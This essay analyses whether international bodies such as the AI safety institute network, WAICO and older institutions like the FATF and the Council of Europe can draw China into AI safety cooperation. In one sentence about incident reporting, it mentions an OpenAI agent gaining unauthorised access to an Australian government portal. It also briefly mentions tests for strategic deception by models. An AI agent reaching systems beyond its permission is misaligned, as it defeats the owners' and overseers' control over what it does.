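The Council moved much faster in 2022. The Committee of Ministers suspended Russia's rights of representation on 25 February, the day after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine began. Russia announced on 15 March that it was leaving, and the Committee expelled it the next day with immediate effect. No member had been expelled before (Gevorgyan, 2025, *The European Court of Human Rights' Jurisdictional and Procedural Challenges*). Giegerich (2022) argues in *Struggling for Europe's Soul* that the expulsion was inevitable because Russia had begun actively undermining the Council's values.

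The Council tried to hold Russia to human rights judgments after its membership ended. Russia may still attend the Committee's meetings about its own cases, without a vote, but it has refused to come, and in March 2022 it ended all contact over the judgments. The FATF, which admitted China with poor ratings and kept assessing it, has kept more of Russia's cooperation than the Council has, even after suspending Russia's membership. A bad rating can hurt Russian banks abroad, while the Russian government loses little by ignoring a human rights judgment.

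Ordinary Russians lost the most from the expulsion. The Court can consider only events up to 16 September 2022, when the Convention ceased to apply to Russia. Anyone the police have beaten or jailed for protesting since then can still complain to UN bodies, but these bodies cannot issue binding judgments. FLAC, an Irish legal rights organisation, counted 17,450 applications pending against Russia around the time of the expulsion. The Court is still working through them. According to its country profile, it delivered 156 judgments on Russia in 2025 and had 6,642 applications pending in July 2026.

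Russia no longer pays people who win judgments against it. A law passed in June 2022 ended compliance with judgments that became final after Russia's expulsion. OVD-Info (2025), a Russian group that helps detained protesters, said the cases it brought with the Memorial Human Rights Center had won nearly 2,400 people a total of more than €10 million, which the government refuses to pay. Lawyers continue with these cases partly because the judgments could guide reforms under a future government. The Council keeps a public register of what Russia owes, including interest.

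## China and the international network of AI safety institutes

China has never held any status in the international network of AI safety institutes. It has taken part in international work on AI safety piecemeal, often through individual scientists. The Network's members have published no conditions for joining, so they have given China no equivalent of the list of 25 commitments with which Russia entered the Council of Europe.

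### The first day at Bletchley

The British government focused the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park on the gravest risks from the most capable AI systems, and decided that a meeting on those risks needed China. The decision was controversial, and China was invited to only part of the summit. Its delegation attended the first day and signed the Bletchley Declaration, as did 27 other countries and the European Union. On the second day, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak met a smaller group of governments and AI companies that did not include China. The group agreed that governments should help test new models before release.

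China could therefore discuss the risks but had no part in the plan to test the models. It did accept the declaration's warning of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from frontier AI, quoted in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025). The signatories also resolved to support an "internationally inclusive network of scientific research on frontier AI safety", as DigiChina points out.

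Six months later, other governments began to build a network without China. Chinese representatives attended the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, where the Chinese developer Zhipu AI signed the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments. But China did not sign the Seoul Statement of Intent, in which ten countries and the European Union agreed to connect their institutes. The statement was an annex to a leaders' declaration that referred to protecting democratic values. That wording would have made it awkward for China to sign, though Singapore did.

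When the Network held its first meeting in San Francisco that November, China was not a member, and only individual Chinese experts attended, with permission, some of the sessions. The official fact sheet on the launch (NIST, 2024) lists "scientists from non-Network governments" among the participants. This was close to observer status in practice, but it gave China no right to attend later meetings.

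Nobody has explained publicly why China was left out. DigiChina reports three private theories: Chinese agencies were slow to set up an institute, the organisers wanted only like-minded partners, or Chinese officials feared the embarrassment of announcing an institute and then not being invited. These theories are compatible, since officials who expected a refusal had little reason to hurry. According to Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, the Chinese delegation to the Paris summit of February 2025 saw the Network as an American effort to standardise model testing within the West and so create a regulatory framework that excluded China.

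### Joint tests and shared methods

The Network's members compare testing methods so that a test result from one country means the same thing in another, but the Network does not regulate AI. Before the San Francisco meeting, the American, British and Singaporean institutes led a joint test of Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model that anyone could download. They tested its general academic knowledge, its performance in several languages, and its tendency to invent facts when answering from a given text. According to NIST, the exercise showed that small differences in method can affect the results. A government that relies on a foreign institute's score therefore needs to know exactly how the institute produced it.

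Because the model was open, no company had to reveal its secrets for the exercise. A Chinese laboratory could have run the same tests without learning anything sensitive about an American system.

The members also agreed on a common approach to risk assessment. Among other things, assessments should be transparent and reproducible. Governments and foundations promised more than $11 million for research on synthetic content, such as faked images. Of this, $3.8 million was to come through the American aid agency USAID, which the Trump administration has since largely dismantled.

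The Network's emphasis shifted after the change of government in Washington. In June 2025 the US institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. At a meeting in San Diego that December, the members dropped "safety institutes" from the Network's name and made the United Kingdom its coordinator, following the initial American chairmanship. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presented the Network's work as a way to build public trust and speed the adoption of AI. The change of name has not so far made the Network easier to open to China, although in principle a forum for the science of measurement should be easier to open than an alliance for safety.

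In July 2026 the members met in Seoul, alongside a large machine learning conference, and completed their first best-practice document. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes it as advice for independent evaluators. The document covers how to choose benchmarks that fit an evaluation's purpose, make results comparable, draw out a model's full abilities, keep logs and find errors. The members plan to work next on AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision.

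The document is public, so China can use it without being a member, but it has no part in writing it and no access to any information the members share privately. The members evidently think that general advice on elicitation is safe to publish, even though specific techniques can be sensitive. The Canadian institute proposed a similar division in a companion article, arguing that evaluators should be open about their aims and methods but withhold details such as test questions on biological weapons and techniques for defeating a model's safeguards.

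### Ten members and no rule for an eleventh

The Network began with ten members and still had the same ten in July 2026. NIST called them "initial members", which implied that others would follow, and said that they would discuss governance when they met in San Francisco. No public document has since set out who may apply, what an applicant must show or who decides.

The first ten members don't appear to have been chosen by a consistent rule either. Germany and Italy signed the Seoul Statement but did not become members. Kenya had not signed it, yet the US secretaries of state and commerce announced in September 2024 that it would take the last place, according to CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024). Members did not need a dedicated institute. The mission statement of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) also refers to "government mandated offices",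 and Australia announced its institute only a year after the network's launch. India set up an institute in January 2025 but is still not a member.

The Network's members have admitted nobody else, so China's continued absence is weaker evidence that they decided against admitting it than it first appears. But the Network has no rule for admitting new members, which creates the same problem as in the missile export group, whose informal criteria gave China no steps to follow. A Chinese official arguing at home for more openness could not point to anything China would get in return. Researchers have proposed tiered membership, but the Network has not adopted it.

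Some members have dealt with Chinese organisations on their own. Singer and colleagues report that the British institute has approached several, and that Singapore has worked with the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence on red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses.

### The China AI Safety and Development Association

China's counterpart to the foreign AI safety institutes, the China AI Safety and Development Association, appeared in February 2025 at a side event of the Paris summit. It describes itself as China's representative in dialogue with those institutes. Singer and colleagues, who interviewed dozens of people for their study, trace it to a small group of well-connected Chinese experts who wanted an equivalent of the institutes announced at Bletchley. During 2024, rival groups in Beijing and Shanghai seemed to be competing for the role. The government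 avoided choosing between most of them by supporting a coalition of eight existing institutions.

| Kind | Institutions | Role in AI safety |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Universities | Tsinghua University, Peking University | Tsinghua provides the association's address and several of its best-known experts |
| Research institutes | Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, Shanghai AI Laboratory, Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences | The Beijing academy and the Shanghai laboratory evaluate models |
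| Bodies under the industry ministry | China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), China Center for Information Industry Development | CAICT evaluates models; the other body works mainly on industrial development |

The experts include Xue Lan, who advises China's cabinet, and Andrew Yao, the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, computer science's highest honour. Yao told a Shanghai conference in 2024 that, if people did nothing about advanced AI, "we are going to be eliminated". Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, has been the association's main public advocate.

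The association has real but ill-defined links to the state. Fu said the experts had established it "with government support", and an official of the state planning commission later confirmed this, according to *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, an AI Frontiers article by the same three researchers. All eight institutions work under state supervision. But no ministry has publicly taken charge of the association, so it is unclear whether a promise from its experts would bind anyone.

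Observers disagree about whether the association counts as an AI safety institute. The official programme in Paris listed it as the Chinese equivalent of one. Geopolitechs called it "a loose network without a secretariat or executive body", and suspected that the government had not yet decided what it wanted. Some months later, AI Frontiers found that the association still had no staff or budget of its own. The British institute, by comparison, started with £50 million a year and more than 100 staff.

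Being a coalition is a poor reason to dismiss the association, since Canada, France and India also assembled their institutes from existing bodies, and France is a full member of the Network. But a secretariat under the French prime minister steers the French institute, so foreign partners know who answers for it. In China, they can talk to a group of respected experts, but no office answers for the association. The association therefore seems to be a counterpart for dialogue. The Shanghai AI Laboratory or CAICT would be a more useful partner for comparing test results, because they do the testing.

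The association's English name puts "safety" before "development", and its Chinese name reverses the order. Singer and colleagues think this may reflect an effort to stress safety abroad and growth at home. They attribute the government's support mainly to its wish to take part in international discussions.

If so, the Network influenced China without admitting it as a member, because the existence of foreign institutes gave Chinese leaders a reason to back their own. The result is modest, since an organisation without staff is very easy to create and is therefore a weak screen for how seriously China would test its models.

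American policy has made contact harder. In March 2025 the United States put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence on its Entity List, which restricts transfers of American technology to listed organisations. Conversation remains legal, but AI Frontiers expects a chilling effect because the limits on technical discussion are unclear. An American scientist may need legal advice before sending the academy a test protocol.

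### Chinese scientists on international panels

Chinese experts take part more fully when they represent only themselves. After the Bletchley summit, the British government asked Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, to lead the International AI Safety Report, which reviews the evidence on advanced AI's capabilities and risks. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences sat on its advisory panel. Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin, both of Tsinghua University, were senior advisers, and the writing team included Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation.

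The United Nations also has a scientific panel on AI. Bengio has co-chaired it, according to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026). The General Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members in February 2026, over American opposition. Two are Chinese, and all 40 serve in a personal capacity.

Work of this kind gives governments a common account of the evidence, which helps them even if they distrust each other, but it does not oblige China to do anything. The case for socialisation still looks strongest here, because the same people kept coming and had influence at home. Yao and Xue signed international statements on catastrophic risk alongside Western scientists and then became leading figures in the Chinese association. But they may have come because they were already worried. Some Chinese scientists had voiced such concerns since the late 2010s, before the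 first summit.

### An incident channel with Washington

The United States and China have also talked directly. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls their first official meeting on AI, in Geneva in May 2024, "a mismatch". The Americans sent technical experts, while China sent political and foreign policy officials. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* suggests this was because the US side regarded the talks as a specialised channel for managing risk, whereas China seemed to want cooperation on AI to steady the whole relationship, as climate talks once had.

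Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to hold a new dialogue on AI. Trade negotiators led it this time. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng met in New York in September during trade consultations, and Bessent proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents that affect national security. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the talks as candid and constructive.

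Scholars at Fudan University in Shanghai see an advantage in this arrangement, because the trade teams meet often and have a stable working relationship. They also expect it to shift the dialogue towards export controls. Safety commitments made in a trade bargain could be as easy to withdraw as China's missile promises of the 1990s.

After Xi's state visit to Washington later that month, both governments announced they would hold the dialogue again in November and set up "a bilateral communication channel" for incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two texts, which are almost identical. The main difference is that the American one calls AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for it. Matching published texts are a good sign because neither side can easily deny what it agreed to.

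They agreed to very little, though. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that nobody had said which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other. In June, for example, an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian government portal. It is unclear whether Washington would have to report a similar intrusion into a Chinese system, or how soon it would know about one, since it relies on the company to tell it.

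Both governments also need people who can judge a technical warning. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026) argues that unless agencies can evaluate models and set thresholds, the leaders' endorsement produces "a channel rather than a process". This is a reason for testing bodies to be in contact, as well as trade officials. The analysts quoted in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) were more positive, because working groups can keep a dispute from escalating. Both views can be right, since a hotline is useful in an emergency even if neither country learns from it how the other tests its models.

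### Shenzhen and Paris in November 2026

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), Trump said they had agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI and had discussed superintelligence, though without defining it. The most specific result concerned weapons. Bessent said the next day that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes.

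AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent also described the agreement in the same interview as covering "major military actions". This narrower version might cover only the decision to launch an attack, while the broader one would cover a drone that picks its own target. Xi and President Biden had agreed in November 2024 that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, and the Shenzhen understanding extends that idea to other forces. Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the Shenzhen understanding would work. It would also be hard for an outsider to check whether a human had approved a strike.

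The meeting did not ease the competition over chips. Three days earlier, the US Commerce Department had tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including those in foreign data centres that Chinese companies rent. Bessent said such rivalry would not affect the military agreement. The two leaders were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

China did not sign the other AI agreement of that month, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which came out of a meeting hosted by President Emmanuel Macron of France on 9 November. Six countries signed: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. Ten companies also signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral (Stanciuc 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*), but no leading Chinese developer did. The United States, Google and Meta did not sign either, although Bessent joined the discussion.

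The signatories of the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) promised, among other things, to build a "common framework for the evaluation and risk management of frontier models". This is close to the Network's own work, yet only two of the Network's ten members, Canada and France, signed. The French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration was too weak. Bahrain signed, and V-Dem classes it as a closed autocracy, like China, so the call was evidently not reserved for democracies. Neither China nor the United States signed, so Western exclusion alone can't explain China's absence.

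### Signs of influence in Chinese practice

In December 2024 an industry alliance guided by China's industry ministry released safety commitments signed by 17 companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent. The text closely follows the Frontier AI Safety Commitments made in Seoul seven months earlier, which is good evidence of foreign influence, much as the copied nuclear control list was. But the Seoul text was public and came from a summit that China attended, and the Network was not involved.

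The Seoul commitments require developers to publish a safety framework identifying the risks that would make them act. Two more Chinese companies, MiniMax and 01.AI, signed in early 2025. Later that year, AI Frontiers found that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled the commitments, though compliance elsewhere was patchy too. The Chinese association relaunched the domestic version in July 2025 with slightly more emphasis on frontier risks, but DeepSeek was missing from the list of signatories.

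Published evaluations are more encouraging. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI released a framework for managing frontier risks, along with tests of Chinese and foreign models. The tests covered dangers that Chinese evaluators had rarely examined, such as strategic deception by a model and help with chemical or biological weapons. The laboratory ran them with Inspect, free software written by the British institute. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, saw the results as a sign that Chinese evaluations were converging with American and British ones.

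This is about the clearest foreign influence on Chinese testing so far, and it did not require membership. But Chinese scientists might well have taken up the newer subjects anyway. They had already built SALAD-Bench, a test that covers weapons, cyberattacks and psychological manipulation, before China had an association or the Network had met. The British software made that newer work easier to compare with foreign results.

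The industry ministry's July 2026 benchmark covers six areas, beginning with content safety, and 31 risks in five categories, according to Richard Chen's report. A Chinese standard from February 2024 also lists 31 risks in five categories, the first of which is content that violates "core socialist values". None of the benchmark's six areas is obviously about weapons or loss of control. The benchmark looks like a tool for enforcing China's existing rules, and foreign institutes probably contributed little to its content.

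China has its own reasons to regulate AI. It began regulating recommendation algorithms in 2021 and deepfakes in 2022, well before the Bletchley summit, mainly because its leaders wanted to control what people could read. Their concerns have since widened. In April 2025 the party's Politburo, its top decision-making group, called for systems to monitor AI risks, give warnings and respond to emergencies. In September 2026 the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, urged China to quickly build a comprehensive risk control system, according to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026).

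Foreign contact may have shaped some of this. Singer and colleagues think the experts behind the association may be influencing China's leaders, but a security minister would have reason to want control over powerful software even without hearing from foreign scientists. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that Chinese policymakers largely regard AI as powerful but governable. If so, they will probably accept testing as a normal part of regulation but resist limits on development based on the fear that AI can't be governed.

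## The World AI Cooperation Organization: membership without a test of values

The Network has published no route for China to join, and China has founded the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which is open to any state. Premier Li Qiang proposed WAICO in July 2025, and 29 states signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. The signatories included Russia, Belarus, Cuba and Pakistan, but also democracies such as Brazil and South Africa.

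Eight more states had signed by early August, including Iran, Vietnam and Georgia, according to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026). SESEC follows Chinese standards policy for European standards bodies. None of the 37 states on its list belongs to the OECD. A 38th joined soon afterwards.

WAICO is still at an early stage and has no record yet. China was the first country to ratify the agreement, through its legislature on 6 November, and Russia's government accepted it on 18 November, the Russian state broadcaster Vesti reported. Guo Jiakun, a spokesman for China's foreign ministry, said on 9 November that China was still working to get the organisation running.

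### What the founding agreement creates

A Council takes WAICO's decisions and a Secretariat carries them out. The Council can set up working groups and admit any non-member state or intergovernmental organisation as an observer.

Chinese commentary had promised a tiered and phased path to membership, but the agreement, as SESEC describes it, provides only for members and observers, with no associate status between them. States do not have to start as observers, since those that signed weeks after the founding became members at once. The only phasing so far is that some states signed later than others. Observer status might suit a Western government that wanted to follow WAICO's work without endorsing it.

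The voting and funding rules are less clear. A state television summary that Yicai published lists decision-making procedures among the agreement's contents, but neither that summary nor SESEC's includes the voting rule or identifies who will pay. If China supplied most of the budget, equal votes would count for less because it could withhold money to get its way, as Russia did at the Council of Europe.

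WAICO has three priorities, according to state television. The first is to build AI capacity in developing countries through training, joint research and technical cooperation. The second is to match countries that need AI technology with those that can supply it, and to encourage open-source development. The third is to support the United Nations' role in AI governance. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from the RCC, a group of post-Soviet communications authorities, also lists harmonising technical standards among WAICO's functions.

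China's main specific offer so far is modest. At the conference where WAICO began, President Xi promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses over five years, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). If the places went only to WAICO's other members, each would get about 27 a year.

WAICO offers even less on safety. The agreement commits it to promoting safe and trustworthy AI and to mitigating risks, but none of its three priorities involves testing frontier models, sharing test results or reporting incidents. State television also assured prospective members that joining would bring no "unnecessary" constraints on their AI development. WAICO's work on technical standards could change this if members adopted tests like the Shanghai AI Laboratory's, which cover deception and assistance with weapons. WAICO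 could then spread useful safety practice to countries the Network doesn't reach.

### Fifteen AI institutions compared

A month before the founding, Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, compared the proposed body with fourteen other AI governance institutions and texts. Most of the researchers work at Tsinghua University in Beijing. They recorded how each institution admits members and gave it 0, 0.5 or 1 for its emphasis on each of several principles. Five of these principles make up an index of its orientation:

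orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety)

The index can run from −2, for a body concerned only with rights and safety, to +3. A separate measure of breadth runs from 0 for a closed club to 1 for a body open to every state. Another, of formalisation, counts how many of five features a body has: a published charter, a secretariat, funds of its own, rules for voting and a settled list of members. Some of the results were:

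| Institution or text | Entry rule | Orientation | Breadth | Formalisation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WAICO, as proposed | Open to all states | +2.0 | 1.00 | 1 |
| UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics | Open to all states | +1.0 | 1.00 | 3 |
| Global Partnership on AI | Shared values | −1.0 | 0.50 | 4 |
| The Network | Shared values | −1.0 | 0.25 | 3 |
| EU AI Act | Regional | −2.0 | 0.33 | 5 |

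Guey and colleagues conclude that WAICO would be the first standing organisation to combine membership open to all, no values test and an agenda centred on development. Only China's own 2023 initiative, which is a declaration, had all three features.

The comparison is useful, but the index can't show how seriously WAICO takes safety. A body that fully emphasised safety, sovereignty, development and openness but ignored rights would score 3 − 1 = +2. So would a body that fully emphasised sovereignty and development but ignored everything else, including safety. Because the index puts rights and safety on the same side, it also obscures the possibility that matters most here, that China might cooperate on safety while rejecting outside judgements about rights.

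The study's account of the entry rules is also open to question. Guey and colleagues describe both the Network and the Global Partnership on AI as screening members by their values, but Singapore belongs to both, and Saudi Arabia belongs to the partnership. The study relied on founding statements, which are better evidence of the members a body sought than of those it later accepted. The researchers also acknowledge that they had not yet tested whether independent coders would give the same scores.

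They coded WAICO from a proposal, so its formalisation score is already out of date. WAICO now has a charter, a secretariat and a list of members, which would raise the score from 1 to at least 3, level with the Network's. They predicted, correctly so far, that WAICO would attract mainly developing countries, set no political condition for entry and share few members with the Global Partnership on AI. Only three of the 37 states on SESEC's list (Brazil, Senegal and Serbia) belong to both. The predictions were fairly safe, though, because reports of which regions China was inviting had already appeared.

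### Sovereign equality and control of information

China presents WAICO as a remedy for unequal representation. In November, the state newspaper Economic Daily argued that developing countries have far too little voice in AI governance. UN Secretary-General António Guterres made a similar point in Shanghai, saying that "every nation needs a seat at the table," according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

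The complaint has substance. The Network has one member from Africa and none from Latin America. Guey and colleagues scored each institution from 0 to 2 on how far it tries to close the gap between rich and poor countries in AI. Of the eight Western and like-minded institutions, six scored 0 and none scored 2.

The Chinese government also uses sovereign equality to argue that states should not judge how others govern technology. Its July 2026 position paper for a UN meeting calls on countries to "respect each other's digital sovereignty" and affirms their right to choose their own paths. The Next Web's *China’s AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* contrasts this with the European idea of digital sovereignty, which mostly means control over infrastructure and data, "rather than a right to be left alone by other governments".

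Critics object that a right to be left alone protects state control of information. A government that censors its internet can dismiss foreign criticism as interference, and WAICO's members include Belarus, Iran and Myanmar. WAICO's work on standards could also help such governments. A government that wanted chatbots to avoid politics could adapt China's 2024 standard, which puts "core socialist values" first, and present the result as an AI safety measure.

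WAICO has not yet promoted any such standard, and members like Brazil would have reason to resist one. SESEC considers it an open question whether WAICO will be genuinely pluralist or will lead its members to adopt Chinese standards. The answer depends partly on the voting rule and on how many members have the expertise to propose alternatives.

Sovereign equality could also make it harder for WAICO to introduce inspections or peer review. But China does not always treat outside review as incompatible with sovereign equality. It has accepted repeated evaluations by the FATF, which also evaluates its other members.

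### What an easy alternative does to a ladder

An organisation that requires only statehood for membership gives states an alternative, which can make graduated participation elsewhere less attractive. A Chinese official who wanted to accept observer status in the Network would now have to explain why China should settle for a lesser role there when it hosts an organisation of its own.

The more the two organisations' benefits overlap, the less the Network can demand of a state that already belongs to WAICO. Suppose a place in the Network is worth 10 to a state and WAICO membership is worth 5, but 3 of each comes from the same benefit, such as international standing. If a WAICO member joins the Network, its total rises from 5 to 12, because the shared 3 counts only once. The place in the Network therefore adds 7 instead of 10.

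WAICO overlaps with the Network mainly in giving members standing and a voice. It runs no joint tests of frontier models, so a state that wants to compare its test results with other countries' still has reason to approach the Network. WAICO therefore weakens a graduated participation scheme that offers mostly prestige much more than one that offers technical work. But the Network already publishes its general advice on testing, so it would have to offer China something more, such as a place in joint tests or early notice of incidents.

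Kenya has been a member of the Network since 2024 and was a founding member of WAICO, so a state can belong to both. State television also promised that joining WAICO would not affect members' cooperation with others.

Many developing countries have a larger alternative than WAICO, because they can use Chinese AI without joining anything. The Next Web reports that Alibaba's Qwen models passed three billion downloads in six months, compared with 418 million for Google's Gemma and 227 million for Meta's Llama during 2026. A participation ladder whose main reward was access to capable models would appeal little to a country that could download them for free.

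### Pax Silica and the pressure to choose

The US government has considered pressing states to choose a side. In December 2025 it launched Pax Silica, a group meant to secure AI supply chains, such as those for chips and minerals. The other founders were Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United Kingdom, and the group had 25 signatories by August 2026. Another American initiative, the AI Opportunity Statement, attracted 35 countries in June.

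The State Department then drafted a letter warning those 35 countries against "duplicative initiatives" and telling them that "to be part of everything is to be part of nothing". The department had not sent the letter when The Next Web reported on it, about a month after WAICO's founding. The draft mentions neither China nor WAICO, but The Next Web had little doubt that WAICO was the target. It also noted that a state can belong to both WAICO and Pax Silica.

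Chinese commentators have used the episode to argue that Washington is dividing the world. Li Yong, of the China Society for WTO Studies, accused it of "drawing a digital curtain". The charge is less persuasive because the letter was not sent, but a demand for exclusive loyalty would help China make its case.

Such a demand would also make a ladder less attractive to states that value WAICO. In the earlier example, a state that had to leave WAICO to join the Network would go from 5 to 10, so its gain would fall from 7 to 5. A small country that badly needed American chips might still comply. China is very unlikely to leave an organisation it founded and hosts, so the same rule in the Network would permanently exclude it.

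Pax Silica includes non-democracies. Singapore, which V-Dem classes as an electoral autocracy, was a founder. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, monarchies whose rulers face no elections, signed in January 2026. Oman, a neighbouring monarchy, helped to found WAICO instead. These Gulf states have similar political systems, so regime type doesn't explain why they joined different groups. Membership of Pax Silica, the American group, seems to depend more on what a state can contribute to the supply chain and how closely it works with Washington. The Gulf monarchies can offer capital and cheap energy for data centres.

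Washington's existing work with autocracies makes it harder to defend a values test for China in an AI safety institution, because Chinese officials could cite that work. A test of alignment with the United States would be more consistent with American practice, but it would be useless as a step toward fuller participation because China could not stop being America's main rival in AI. A workable step would require something China could choose to do, such as publishing test results or admitting inspectors.

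## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The table sets out the six older cases and the two AI bodies. For the Network, the entries describe what outsiders have done without joining.

| Institution | Highest status open to outsiders | Entry test | Who judges it | What the entrant gains | Practice that changed | When relations broke down |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
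| FATF | Member | A minister's promise, then peer review | All members, by consensus | A say in standards; help with access to foreign banking markets | China rewrote its laws and prosecuted more launderers | Members suspended Russia, which kept its duties |
| IAEA | Member, with a possible Board seat | Respect for the UN Charter | Board and General Conference | Technical help; a voice on other states' compliance | China opened a few civilian sites; Iran gave extra access for about seven years | Iran and North Korea shut inspectors out |
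| Export control groups | Member | Export record, judged informally | All members, by consensus | A vote on rules and control lists | China copied the lists but kept supplying Pakistan | The missile group left China's application pending |
| Arctic Council | Observer | Seven written criteria | The eight Arctic states, by consensus | Attendance and documents | Little that is traceable to the Council | Seven members stopped meeting Russia, and observers lost contact |
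| OECD | Member, or associate in one committee | Policy reviews, plus a values test for members | All members | A part in writing rules, notably on tax | China fixed tax treaties; Russia passed a bribery law and barely enforced it | Members ended Russia's accession talks, then suspended it |
| Council of Europe | Member | Rule of law and human rights | Governments, after the Assembly's opinion | A vote and recognition as a European democracy | Russia stopped executions and reformed some laws | Members expelled Russia, which stopped complying |
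| The Network | None published | None published | No published rule | Joint tests and private exchanges | Chinese developers and testers borrowed public texts and software | No break, since China never joined |
| WAICO | Member | Statehood | No real test to judge | Training places and a voice | None yet | No break yet |

In the older institutions, governments changed their laws more readily than their conduct. Passing a law changes little until someone enforces it, and foreigners can read the law, so it is the natural thing for a government to offer. An explanation of why practice changed has to cover what governments did as well as what laws they passed.

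### Rewards and whether members can withhold them

The FATF case fits the idea that entrants change their practices most when they have the most to gain, because a bad result could have hurt China's banks abroad. The 1997 bargain also fits, because China tightened its nuclear export rules to revive a trade agreement with the United States.

The IAEA fits the pattern least well of these cases. China already had its Board seat when it accepted inspections, and because a seat never depended on inspections at home, it gave China no reason to accept more of them. South Africa built its bombs after losing its seat. States that received help with the nuclear fuel cycle were, if anything, more likely to seek weapons.

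Making a reward depend on a particular change seems to matter more than the size of the reward. The best evidence comes from Eastern Europe. *International Actors on the Domestic Scene* (Kelley 2004) covers laws on ethnic minorities in Estonia, Latvia, Romania and Slovakia from 1991 to 1999. Kelley interviewed 76 people and divided the record into 64 cases, each covering one issue under one government. European institutions stayed out of 20 cases and used only persuasion, praise or shaming in 25. In the other 19, they also made membership of the European Union or the Council of Europe depend on the law.

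Governments ended up with laws that met international standards in almost three-quarters of the cases with a membership condition, and in only two of the 25 with persuasion alone. When domestic opposition was strong, Kelley's statistical model gave a 3% chance of a satisfactory law with persuasion alone and a 57% chance with a condition added.

In Estonia, the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) argued for years that stateless children should be able to become citizens. Parliament agreed in December 1998, a month after an EU progress report criticised the delay. Persuasion was still useful, because the OSCE and the Council of Europe often supplied the content of laws that governments passed to satisfy the EU.

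The Council of Europe required Latvia to change its citizenship law before joining, but admitted Russia on promises of later reform. In 1994 Latvia dropped a quota that would have kept hundreds of thousands of Russian speakers from ever becoming citizens, and it joined in 1995. Russia joined in 1996 and never kept some of its main promises. Latvia had stronger reasons to want a place in Western institutions, so the comparison at best suggests that requiring changes before entry works better than accepting promises.

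Kelley's results probably overstate what conditions could do with China. The four governments wanted EU membership badly, and no AI institution offers anything close to it. Conditions were also less reliable under the two leaders Kelley classed as authoritarian, Vladimir Mečiar in Slovakia and Ion Iliescu in Romania. Of the 17 cases under them, with and without conditions, 12 ended in laws that fell short. Mečiar's coalition failed to pass a law against "subversive" rallies after a few of its deputies defected as an EU assessment approached, but foreign institutions can't expect similar defections in China's legislature. Kelley also measured mainly legislation, which governments change more easily than other parts of their practice.

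Selection bias is a smaller problem here than in most such studies, because the institutions intervened more often where domestic opposition was strong, which should have made them look less effective than they were. But all four states were already trying to join Western institutions, so we can infer little from the results about states that are not trying to join.

### Continued review

FATF evaluators criticised the same gap in Chinese law in 2007 and 2019, and China closed it in 2021, which supports the case for continued review. The Council of Europe is the strongest counterexample. It examined Russia more closely than any other institution in the table examined a member, yet its court delivered 3,500 judgments on Russia and kept finding the same faults.

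The OECD allows a closer comparison, since it used peer review for both China's tax treaties and Russia's law on foreign bribery. Many of China's treaties met the standard, while Russia did not fix the basic flaw in its bribery law. Since both countries faced review, it can't explain the difference. A better explanation is how much each government stood to gain by complying.

A review changes conduct only if someone can act on the information it produces, as foreign banks can act on a bad FATF report. This reading depends partly on China's tax record. Selection bias is a serious problem there, because China chose to join the tax project and stayed out of the bribery convention.

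### Narrow subjects

A narrow subject should make compliance easier, because the state gives up less and outsiders know what to check. China's tax treaties fit this as a narrow case, and the Council of Europe fits it as a broad one, since its mandate covered much of what a government does to its citizens.

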